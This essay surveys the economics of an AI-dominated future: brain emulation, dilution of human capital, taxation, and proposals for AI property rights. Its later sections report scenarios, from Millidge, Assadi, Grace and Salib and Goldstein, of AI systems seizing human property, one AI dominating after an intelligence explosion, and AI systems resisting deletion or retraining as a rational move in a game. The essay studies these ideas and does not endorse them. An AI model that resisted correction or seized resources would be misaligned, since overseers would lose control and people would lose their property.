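People who want to merge with AI answer Bostrom by proposing to let the computer do the thinking. Vance's *The Merge* describes this as a Silicon Valley idea of human and artificial intelligence becoming one. Some investors expect that people may feel compelled to augment their brains, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

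The slide deck *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that a brain implant would become part of the person who uses it, as a bicycle or keyboard does. At first the brain would be far more powerful than the silicon attached to it. As the connection improved, the silicon would catch up and then do almost all the work, but "it's all still you". Markets and the danger from AI would eventually push people to give up the biological part altogether.

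Even if the deck is right about identity, an employer would pay only for what the brain added to the silicon's work, which could be very little. The merged person would earn the rest only if she owned the silicon. That income would come from capital rather than work, and she could have earned it without an operation.

Merging with AI might help people control AI systems more than it helps them earn wages. Someone directly connected to an AI system might notice a mistake sooner than someone who reads its reports. But she could correct the mistake only as fast as she could understand it and decide what to do.

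### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain with software. A scanner would record the structure of a particular brain, and a computer would simulate it in enough detail for the simulation to think and act as that person would. An emulation could run faster on faster hardware, and its owner could copy it, so it would avoid the limits on every other form of enhancement.

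Nobody is close to mapping the complete wiring of a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human brain. The human sample produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole human brain, roughly 1.2 million times larger, would need about 1.7 billion terabytes.

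AI is speeding up the work of tracing neurons through the images, so size may not be the hardest problem. A wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not simulate all of the worm's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fly in 2024. Their simple simulation, built from the fly's wiring, correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding, though predicting a reflex is much less than reproducing an individual's memories.

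### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out what would happen if emulation succeeded. He calls emulated people "ems". An employer who needs another lawyer can copy an em who already is one, with all her training. Copying is profitable as long as a lawyer earns more than she costs to run, so if running an em costs $2 an hour and lawyers earn $50, people will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $2. That is subsistence for an em, since it just covers hardware, energy and cooling.

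Many people would refuse to be copied, but Hanson's scenario needs only a few volunteers, because he expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand very productive people. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and the economy would double roughly every month. Biological humans could not compete for jobs and would have to live on investments or charity. Ems would work most of the time, though life at subsistence level might be quite comfortable, because a pleasant virtual office costs little more to simulate than a grim one.

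Governments could try to keep em wages up by limiting copying or setting a minimum wage. Hanson replies that places with looser rules would grow faster and dominate the economy. But that would happen only if they could sell freely to everyone else, so a broad international agreement might keep em wages higher for some time.

A bigger difficulty is that Hanson assumed emulation would come before other forms of AGI, but AI companies have made rapid progress without copying any brain. If AGI arrives first, ems will have to compete with it, and they may be inefficient. If an em needed $10^{18}$ operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range for a human brain, and an AI system could do the same job with $10^{15}$, the em could earn only a thousandth of what it cost to run. Engineers could remove the parts of the simulation that didn't contribute to work, but each cut would make the em less like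 the person it came from.

Successful ems would arguably keep humans relevant, since an em that had a woman's memories, tastes and sense of humour, and believed it was her, would have a fair claim to be human. If ems counted as human and did most of the work, the labour share might stay fairly high, and the human share with it. But almost all of the eight billion people now alive would have no part in this success, since they would have neither jobs nor copies of themselves at work. Even the woman who was copied might not benefit. Current mapping methods slice up dead brain tissue, so a sceptic could say that she had died and a program resembling her had taken her job. Ems would also have very little bargaining power, because an employer could replace one that asked for a raise with another copy of the same person.

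### How fast people would have to improve

All these routes face the same arithmetic if they leave people with a limited multiple of their former ability. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage depends on how much compute their work saves. If an enhancement lets everyone do $k$ times as much, each person saves $k$ times as much compute and can earn $k$ times as much. The labour share becomes

$$\frac{kW}{kW + Q},$$

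where $W$ is the compute that would replace all human work without enhancement and $Q$ is the compute that machines supply.

If $W = 100$ and $Q = 9{,}900$, labour starts with 1% of income. An enhancement that made everyone ten times as productive, far more than any existing technology could achieve, would raise labour's share to 9.2%. If compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the share would fall back to 1% after about two years and five months, and below 0.1% after five years. Labour's share would stay constant only if $k$ also grew 2.6-fold a year, which would make people about 14,000 times as productive after a decade.

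Embryo selection would fall far short of keeping people competitive. Even on the generous assumption that each IQ point raises a person's output by 2%, a gain of five points would add only about 10%, which compute growing 2.6-fold a year would offset in five weeks. The children would also need some 20 years to grow up, and in that time compute would increase 190-fold even if it grew by only 30% a year.

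A biological brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, so it can't expand the way a data centre can. An emulated brain could keep up in principle, because it runs on compute and can use more of it every year. So could the silicon part of a person merged with a machine. In both cases, however, the growth comes from hardware, and the hardware's owner can charge for it.

Enhancement matters less where labour's share of income doesn't depend on competing with machines. In Bara's model, people keep a fixed fraction of income because machines can't do some physical work, and that fraction would stay the same if people became twice as good at that work. Audiences who want a human singer also don't need the singer to have a higher IQ.

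### What enhancement could still do

A better brain could still benefit an individual even if people's share of the economy shrinks. Someone who became 25% more productive could earn up to 25% more for as long as people earned wages at all. Enhancement would also delay the day when AI could do her work for less. If the cost of AI for her kind of work fell 4.7-fold a year, the slower of the rates that Roodman and Bye found for abilities AI already has, doubling her output would delay that day by about five months. A tenfold gain would delay it by a year and a half, which could be enough time to pay off a mortgage or build up savings.

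The slow routes look much more promising if AI progress is slow. If governments paused AI development, or if physical limits held compute growth to a few per cent a year, gains that take a generation would have time to accumulate. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human ability contributes greatly to scientific progress as well as to incomes, so cleverer people would also make everyone else richer.

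Oversight may be the strongest reason to invest in enhancement, because people who check AI's work don't need to match its output, only to understand it well enough to catch serious mistakes. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to check a contract drafted by AI. If she catches one mistake in ten and saves the client $100 on average, she isn't worth hiring. If enhancement let her catch three in ten, she would save the client $300 on average and be worth hiring. This works only while enhanced people can catch AI's mistakes, and a superintelligence's mistakes could quickly become too hard for them to catch.

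A superintelligence that people could trust might also design much better enhancements than anything available today. Clinical trials would still take years, because doctors would have to wait to see how patients fared, but the AI's designers could upgrade it as soon as they had tested the new software.

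## Could people prosper as owners while their share of wealth shrinks?

People who can't compete with machines as workers might still live off the income from owning them. Human owners do very well in Robin Hanson's growth model, but only because the model assumes that people keep a constant fraction of the capital. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) disputes that assumption in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Even supposing that people start out owning everything, the rule of law survives and no AI system takes anything by force, he expects the human share of wealth to shrink towards zero, though he thinks people would probably live far better than they do now.

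### How owners could lose ground without a fight

The most profitable kind of capital may change, and today's owners might be slow to switch. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. The best returns then moved to factories and railways, and industrialists who had started with much less money overtook the landlords. People today own company shares, houses and patents, but the most profitable property in an AI economy might be compute, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

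Investors usually deal with this problem by buying an index fund, which spreads their money across many companies. Millidge argues that no fund covers everything. An index of large listed companies leaves out start-ups, where much of the growth happens in a period of upheaval. Some start-ups also grow so fast from their own profits that they need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares.

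Owners may also fail to collect everything their property earns. Suppose a woman rents out compute for $10 an hour, and an AI agent uses an hour of it to do work worth $12. If the agent can keep money, it now has $2 to invest. She could charge $12 if she knew what the hour was worth to that agent, but the next agent might earn only $10.50, and both know much better than she does what they can earn. By contrast, according to Millidge, medieval landlords could set rents that took nearly all of the surplus because harvests were predictable enough.

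Shareholders have a similar problem with human managers, who know and care more about a company than an investor with small stakes in a thousand companies does. AI managers would also think faster than the owners and might coordinate better with one another. Millidge therefore expects people to lose practical control of their companies well before they lose their shares. That could also reduce their income, because unchecked managers may reinvest profits that shareholders would rather receive as dividends.

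### The arithmetic of dilution

Millidge's most general argument is that the owners' losses compound if any of the new value goes to others. If AI systems receive 1% of the value in each round of growth, they own part of the capital in the next round, and the original owners' share keeps falling. He calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep hold of a growing economy without capturing all of the new value.

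To see how fast this works, count each doubling of the economy as one round. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of human ownership that passes to AI systems in each round. If people start with everything, then after $n$ doublings

$$\text{human share} = (1-\lambda)^n, \qquad \text{human wealth} = \big(2(1-\lambda)\big)^n,$$

where wealth is a multiple of its starting level.

| Ownership lost per doubling | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth after 10 doublings |
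|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% | 926 times the start |
| 10% | 6.6 | 35% | 357 times |
| 25% | 2.4 | 6% | 58 times |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.01% | about a tenth |

A 1% leak is much less of a threat than Millidge suggests. If people lose 1% of their share each time the economy doubles, their wealth still nearly doubles, and their share takes 69 doublings to halve. By then the economy would be about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times larger. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so if energy use grew in step with the economy, the economy would be using the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings. People would still own 64% of everything at that point.

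A 50% leak keeps human wealth flat, and a larger one shrinks it. Millidge writes that incumbents today probably keep less than half of the total value. That would be near the 50% threshold if newcomers take about half of all wealth, but not if they take half of only the new wealth. Suppose that people own 100, that their capital earns another 100 as the economy doubles, and that AI systems get half of the gain. People then own 150 out of 200. Their share has fallen by a quarter and their wealth has risen by half, which puts them in the 25% row of the table. Losing part of the new wealth can slow the growth of human wealth, but it can't reduce it.

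Spending also shrinks people's share of wealth. Suppose that all capital earns 45% a year, the growth rate in Hanson's model, and that AI systems start with 1% of it and reinvest everything. If people spend 4% of their wealth each year, the AI systems own half of all capital after about 164 years. If people spend 20%, it takes about 31 years.

### What happened to the aristocracy

Millidge cites the landed aristocracy as historical evidence. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with control of the political system and most of the capital, when railways and factories needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years, they were minor players at best.

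Swedish records support him on the overall decline. *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) estimates the wealth of living nobles from inventories of the property that nobles left when they died. Nobles made up less than 0.5% of the population, and their share of private wealth fell from 29% in 1750 to 5% in 1900. The average noble was 60 times as rich as the average Swede at the start of that period and 19 times as rich at the end, according to the working-paper version, *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017). The average noble's fortune would still have grown if the average Swede's wealth rose to more than about three times its 1750 level.

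The details fit Millidge's explanation less well. The high nobility, the counts and barons, moved further into land, which rose from 37% to 69% of their wealth, and they pulled ahead of the low nobility, who put more of their money into loans, shares and bonds. If new forms of capital had ruined the nobles, those who held on to land should have done worst. Bengtsson and colleagues find that land prices had risen much faster than consumer prices. But the counts and barons were richer to begin with, so their choice of assets may not be the main reason they did better. Averages also hid a widening split among the nobles. In 1750, about one in ten was no richer than the average Swede. In 1900, 40% were poorer than average, while some of the largest fortunes in the country still belonged to nobles.

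British peers kept their wealth for longer. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) finds that their wealth began to fall only after the First World War, long after Britain had industrialized, and that it was not linked to the price of farmland. Peers' average wealth then dropped from over £20 million in today's money to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Other rich people's share of wealth also fell over this period. Alvaredo and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the richest 1% of Britons held around 70% of the country's wealth at the start of the 20th century and less than 20% in the 1980s. Some of the peers' apparent loss reflected tax avoidance, but the timing suggests that war, taxes and wider equality reduced their wealth more than competition from industrialists did.

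It is also unclear whether old fortunes lose their share of wealth because of growth or simply over time. The Swedish nobles lost about 1.2% of their share a year. If that was mainly because heirs squandered money or split it among many children, old owners would lose only a little of their share per doubling in an economy that doubled every two years. If growth itself favours newcomers, as Millidge believes, a faster economy would dilute the old owners faster. Suppose that Swedish private wealth doubled four times between 1750 and 1900. The nobles would then have lost about 36% of their share at each doubling, but would still have grown richer in absolute terms.

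### Would AI systems own or consume anything?

The human share of wealth falls only if AI systems own wealth themselves. When industrialists became richer than landlords, people still owned everything. New forms of capital and start-ups whose shares are hard to buy can likewise move wealth from one person to another indefinitely without lowering the human share.

At present, AI agents don't own what they earn. If a company owns an agent that makes $2 using rented compute, the $2 belongs to the company and so to its shareholders. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build agents that work for themselves, since an obedient one is more useful to a buyer. He expects independent agents to appear anyway, through mistakes, through people who want to cause harm, or because companies that don't want to wait for human approval gradually give AI systems more freedom. He would like governments to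 prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, for example by requiring human control of important systems. That might delay such populations, but he doubts it would work forever.

Most economic models assume that AI is capital that somebody owns and that only people consume, so the human share of wealth can't fall in these models. A modeller who dropped these assumptions would have to decide what AI systems want, how much of their income they save and who enforces their property rights. Even counting the owners would be difficult. If an AI system with $1 million makes a thousand copies of itself, each copy might have a claim to the money, or the law might treat them all as one owner.

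Legal ownership can also matter less than who decides how to use the output. Suppose an AI-run company spends $1 billion on a telescope that no person asked for. If people own the company, the telescope counts as an investment and the human share stays at 100%, whereas if the AI system owns the company, it counts as AI consumption. People consume the same amount either way. If AI managers reinvested 98% of output indefinitely, people could own the whole economy and consume 2% of its output.

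Human owners could produce the same result without losing control. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes an AI industry owned by a few people who already have nearly everything they want. The owners reinvest almost all the returns, so the economy keeps growing while hardly any of the growth reaches other people.

### Who would own the human share?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel assume that people will continue to own the capital and ask which people will own it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and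 wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, capital will no longer need workers, and this correction will disappear.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

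People don't all own the same mix of assets, however. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or compute. Company shares do benefit from automation, but the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. It is even harder for ordinary savers to buy shares in private companies, which hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

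In practice, they expect the rich to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has 100 times the wealth of another, earns 20% a year on it and reinvests nine-tenths of those earnings. The poorer family earns 15% and reinvests half. After 30 years the poorer family is almost nine times as rich as it was, but the richer family has about 1,640 times as much wealth as the poorer one.

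Today, new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than families with old fortunes. That would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich families owned and passed on to their children. A family that spent its capital would have no way to earn it back. Poor countries would also find it hard to catch up with rich ones, because until now they have done so mainly by giving their workers better equipment. Selling oil and minerals would help only a little, since owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the deposits in poor countries.

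In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that Trammell and Patel leap to an extreme case. He accepts that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80%. For it to approach 100% while human work still has some value, he argues, investors must keep adding machines for ever, and each extra machine must pay for itself however many already exist. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, the next chip has to earn 33% of its price a year. At some point it might earn less than that, and capital would stop building up.

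But chips lose value so fast because newer ones do more for the same money. The total work machines can do may therefore keep growing even as the value of each machine collapses. Albrecht's argument is stronger if land or energy becomes scarce, because each extra machine then adds less output than the last. Even then, scarce land wouldn't necessarily help workers or reduce inequality, because the gains could go to landowners.

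A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay makes the opposite complaint, citing Millidge to argue that AI systems will probably end up with the capital and the human share will fall to roughly zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. Wealth could be very unequal even if people keep all the capital, but the remedies depend on who owns it, because governments know how to tax a few rich families and nobody has yet tried to tax an AI system that owns itself.

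### How large would transfers have to be?

If output grew 100-fold, a payment to everyone equal to today's average output per person would take 1% of the total, so a small tax could fund it. People could buy less land with that payment than they can now, as in the earlier example of land prices, but they could buy plenty of anything that machines make. If 5% of all income still went to owners of natural resources, a 100% tax on that income would fund a payment to everyone of five times today's average output per person.

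Trammell and Patel see good reasons to tax natural resources more heavily than machines, because a land tax doesn't slow growth or drive land abroad. But they think 5% of income is too little to hold down inequality. They are right, since the owners of machines would keep the other 95%. Still, 5% would be more than enough to keep people comfortable. Whether governments would keep paying people they no longer needed is a harder, political question.

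Governments would also have to find something new to tax. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, Korinek and Lockwood report in *The future of tax policy* (2026). They recommend taxing consumption instead, while people still do most of the consuming. With a 25% tax on everything people buy, $100 buys only $80 worth of goods, so the tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend the money now or in 20 years.

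However, a billionaire can avoid a flat consumption tax by not spending her fortune. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax is efficient, but they also want to stop power from concentrating, which requires spreading capital more widely. They prefer a steep worldwide tax on large fortunes, with especially high rates on large inheritances, because people seem to care less about money they will leave behind than about money they will spend.

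Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt the workers it was meant to help. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 4% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, only projects that earn at least 8% go ahead. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people still live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, the main drawback of the tax is slower growth.

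Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute and robots early on for a similar reason. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution, and would rather tax AI services when consumers buy them. AI companies would presumably prefer that too. Korinek was an unpaid member of an Anthropic advisory council when the article appeared, and the article states that Anthropic had no influence on it.

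### Taxing an AI system that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own the capital and use it for their own purposes. In their model of this case, a single AI entity owns the entire economy, and people live on what the government takes from it each year. They compare this tax to a harvest, because the government has to leave something to grow without making people wait too long to benefit.

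Let $\tau$ be the fraction of the entity's capital that the government takes each year, and let people value next year's satisfaction at $\beta$ times this year's. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the part of people's lifetime satisfaction that depends on the tax is

$$\frac{\ln \tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta \ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

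The first term is the gain from a larger share every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is greatest at $\tau = 1 - \beta$. If people discount the future by about 4% a year, the best tax rate is also about 4%.

Suppose the entity has 100 units of capital, which would grow to 120 in a year without tax. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 to grow. Their income then doubles about every five years, although they own nothing. In another example, Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to wait for money that will arrive when they are already rich. The best tax rate is then about 11%, which more than doubles the first year's payment but slows growth from about 15% a year to 7%.

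A tax of 4.8 units is 24% of the entity's gain of 20, not far from an ordinary corporate tax rate. The model assumes that the entity pays, but collecting the tax would be hard, because an entity that owned everything would have more money for lawyers, lobbyists and security than the government that taxed it.

### Buying a stake early

A government could avoid depending on future taxes by buying shares now. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public investment funds that own part of the AI industry, as well as Universal Basic Capital, which would give every citizen shares. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share any exceptional profits. They see all three as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn an ordinary return, and if AI takes over most work, the shares pay out just as wages disappear.

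Suppose that a public fund owns 10% of all capital and that capital earns 20% a year. The fund pays half of its return to citizens and reinvests the rest, while private owners reinvest 90% of theirs. After 30 years, the fund's share of capital has fallen to about 1.3%, but its annual payments are 17 times as large. That would suit citizens who cared mainly about income, but the fund's votes would have lost most of their influence over how companies behaved.

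Like the index funds Millidge discussed, a public fund could miss much of the growth if it happens in companies that outsiders can't buy into. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for companies to list their shares, or harder for them to stay private. A government could also require every large company to issue new shares to the fund. If people own shares individually, some might sell them and spend the money, and they couldn't replace the shares by working. Trammell and Patel think governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

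Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. If it earns 5% a year and investors send all new money to a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as its high-tax neighbour in about eight years. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled workforce nearby, so investors could build them almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore think a worldwide tax agreement is essential, but that it would be hard to reach because a tax haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries that tried to punish it.

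Inequality between countries may be the hardest part to fix. *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England (Korinek, 2026), calls the challenge most severe for the global distribution of income. Norway's oil fund can buy shares in foreign AI companies, but a country that relies on clothing exports has little money for shares and no AI companies to tax. If its factories closed, its people would depend on foreign governments they did not elect.

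## Would AI systems respect the property of people who produce little?

Dividends, rents and payments from public funds can support people only while somebody enforces people's claims to them. Once AI systems do nearly all the work, including most of the work of courts, banks and police forces, they might be able to take whatever people own. Many AI researchers hope to prevent this by giving AI systems human values, but Robin Hanson thinks shared law matters more.

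Hanson asks his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare. Hardly anyone would start by comparing how people in each country answer surveys about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about employers but just as much about theft. Hanson expects people to be like those retirees once robots are vastly more capable than humans. If the robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves, people should be able to live comfortably on their savings, though they would not be central to the robots' world.

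Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and robots live among each other, so that many alliances include both. It also recommends that the same institutions keep the peace within each group and between them.

But a foreign retiree has protections that humanity would lack. If Spain seized a British pensioner's flat, Britain would object, Spanish shops would lose a customer, and Spaniards who hope to retire themselves might be alarmed. Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* compares AI systems to American workers who give roughly 20% of a six-figure salary to old people, most of whom they have never met. They pay because emigrating or living outside the law would be worse. But American pensioners can also vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. AI systems would need some similar reason to keep paying.

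### The price of a bad precedent

The AI researcher Katja Grace was at first sceptical of Hanson's claim. An AI system seems to gain by robbing a person whenever the property is worth more to it than the cost of the theft plus the value of the lost trade. Suppose a farm is worth $1 million to an AI system, seizing it would cost $100,000, and trade with the farmer is worth $200,000. The AI system would gain $700,000 by seizing the farm. People who produce little are especially exposed, because a thief loses hardly any trade by robbing them.

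Grace changed her mind partly because this calculation involves only one AI system and one person. In a large society, law works even if the powerful aren't kind, because most of them are committed to siding with the victim. A thief who wants to rob a whole minority has to persuade a majority to switch sides at the same time, and anyone he approaches can report him. If the robbery succeeds, the next one is easier to organize, and the robbers could be its victims.

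Guive Assadi develops the point about precedent in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He describes secure property as a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to do so, as drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road. His example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and share the proceeds, which would come to about $3,000 per person. Assadi thinks they don't do this mainly because everyone would worry about being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

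A simple calculation shows how large the fear of being next would have to be. Let $h$ be the human share of all wealth. If AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own, each one's wealth grows by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. Let $q$ be the added chance that an AI system later loses everything because robbery has become normal. On average, the robbery pays only if

$$\frac{1-q}{1-h} > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } q < h.$$

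If humans own half of everything, AI systems gain from robbing them unless the added risk $q$ exceeds 50%. If humans own 1%, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the robbery. A shrinking human share would therefore make people less worth robbing. But $q$ could be tiny too, if AI systems saw so little resemblance between themselves and humans that they didn't take the robbery as a warning.

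Assadi also expects robbery to shrink the economy. He cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–1921 that nationalized industry and requisitioned crops. In an interview, he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war at the time accounts for some of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people who ran the farms and factories. If AI systems ran everything, they could confiscate dividends from idle humans without losing any workers.

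In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked why AI systems wouldn't rob only those who produce nothing and leave every working AI system alone. Assadi replied that AI systems will also become obsolete as better ones appear. An older system with savings would then be in the same position as a human, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that those who produce nothing lose their property.

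Filan then supposed the best AI systems do 60% of the work and never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thought they would still hesitate, because the weaker systems doing the other 40% might go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan objected that the best systems could seize the weaker systems' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. These replies are plausible, but they make the safety of human property depend on the bargaining power of the weaker AI systems.

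### One dominant AI, superb coordinators, or AIs against humans

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if AI systems could settle on a different focal point that suited them better. He considers three.

If a single AI system owned everything and could do all the work itself, it would have nobody to reassure by respecting their property. The usual explanation of how one system could suddenly pull ahead is a software intelligence explosion, which Assadi gives a 5–10% chance. His estimate uses $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. AI that improves its own software progresses faster and faster if $r$ is above 1, while progress gradually slows if $r$ is below 1. Assadi thinks there may be a roughly even chance that $r$ has recently been above 1, but he expects it to be lower when AI systems have to work with a fixed stock of chips and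 generate their own data.

One system could also dominate without a sudden leap in software. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that the first AGI could plausibly be the only AI system that matters. Its millions of copies might share the same goals and act together, and its success might crowd out investment in rivals. Assadi's argument would not apply in that case, because it depends on there being many wary property owners.

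In the second alternative, AI systems that coordinate extremely well respect one another's property but treat humans as humans treat ants. Assadi doubts that AI systems could ever coordinate perfectly, and he thinks a large gap in skill is not enough to exclude people. He borrows Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants because they can't make ants an offer. Ants could earn a wage cleaning the insides of pipes if they understood what a wage was. Humans do understand, and Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although it is far better organized than he could ever be. But the police would stop Amazon if it tried. The law protects the weak when somebody stronger enforces it, and nobody stronger would be there to enforce it against superhuman AI systems.

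Filan's counterexample, which is harder to answer, is that people kill pigs, which plainly don't want to die, without worrying that they are setting a bad example for future AI systems. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never considered how a more capable species might treat them, whereas AI systems will know that more capable ones are coming. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about this a great deal.

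The third alternative gives rights to all AI systems because they are AI, and to no humans. Assadi argues that most possible ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side feels bound to carry out. He sees no reason for all AI systems to unite against all humans when mixed alliances are possible. But he thinks enslaving AI systems would give them one, since slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. He would therefore let AI systems earn wages and own property once they have lasting goals.

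Grace is more worried about the line between humans and machines. If that line is obvious, each AI system can guess which side the others would take in a robbery of humans, without the risk of conspiring with them. Robbing humans would also set less of a precedent, because no other group would be as obvious a next target. So she would welcome many kinds of robots and mixtures of human and machine, and would avoid separate laws for each.

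Assadi expects property rights to encourage alignment as well. An AI system that can demand wages will repay the cost of training it only if it chooses to, so companies would have to build systems that would make that choice. Filan wondered why a company that could train an AI system to hand over its wages would need property rights to keep it safe. Assadi answers that the first systems may be well aligned but their successors' values could drift, and the law would protect people if that happened. He puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

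### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AI systems to have rights, but their argument depends on trade. They start from current law, which lets a company own its AI systems and delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable system that expected this would have reason to resist, and the police and government would side with the company.

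Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between AIs and humans as a two-player game. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, so shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. The first number in each cell of the table is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
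| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

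A law against deleting AI systems could produce peace, but a fragile one. Suppose that under the law, when humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans still do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. But if one side's successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this no longer works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which leaves humans less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting the AIs at all. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, because every protection it gives AI systems reduces what humans get.

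Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages work differently, because trade makes both sides richer. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. Salib and Goldstein assume that each such trade is worth 3 to each side. That is trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. The game becomes:

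| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now possible but not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AIs, they should trade only if they think humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help even if it didn't change the payoffs, because it would signal that humans intended to trade.

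The result is less secure if the players care more about the present than the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each round is worth only $\delta$ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, both sides would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year to prefer trade. With one a week, the limit is about 3%. A less patient player would prefer to attack, however long trade could last. The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000, although an attacker would gain more from people who had grown rich through trade.

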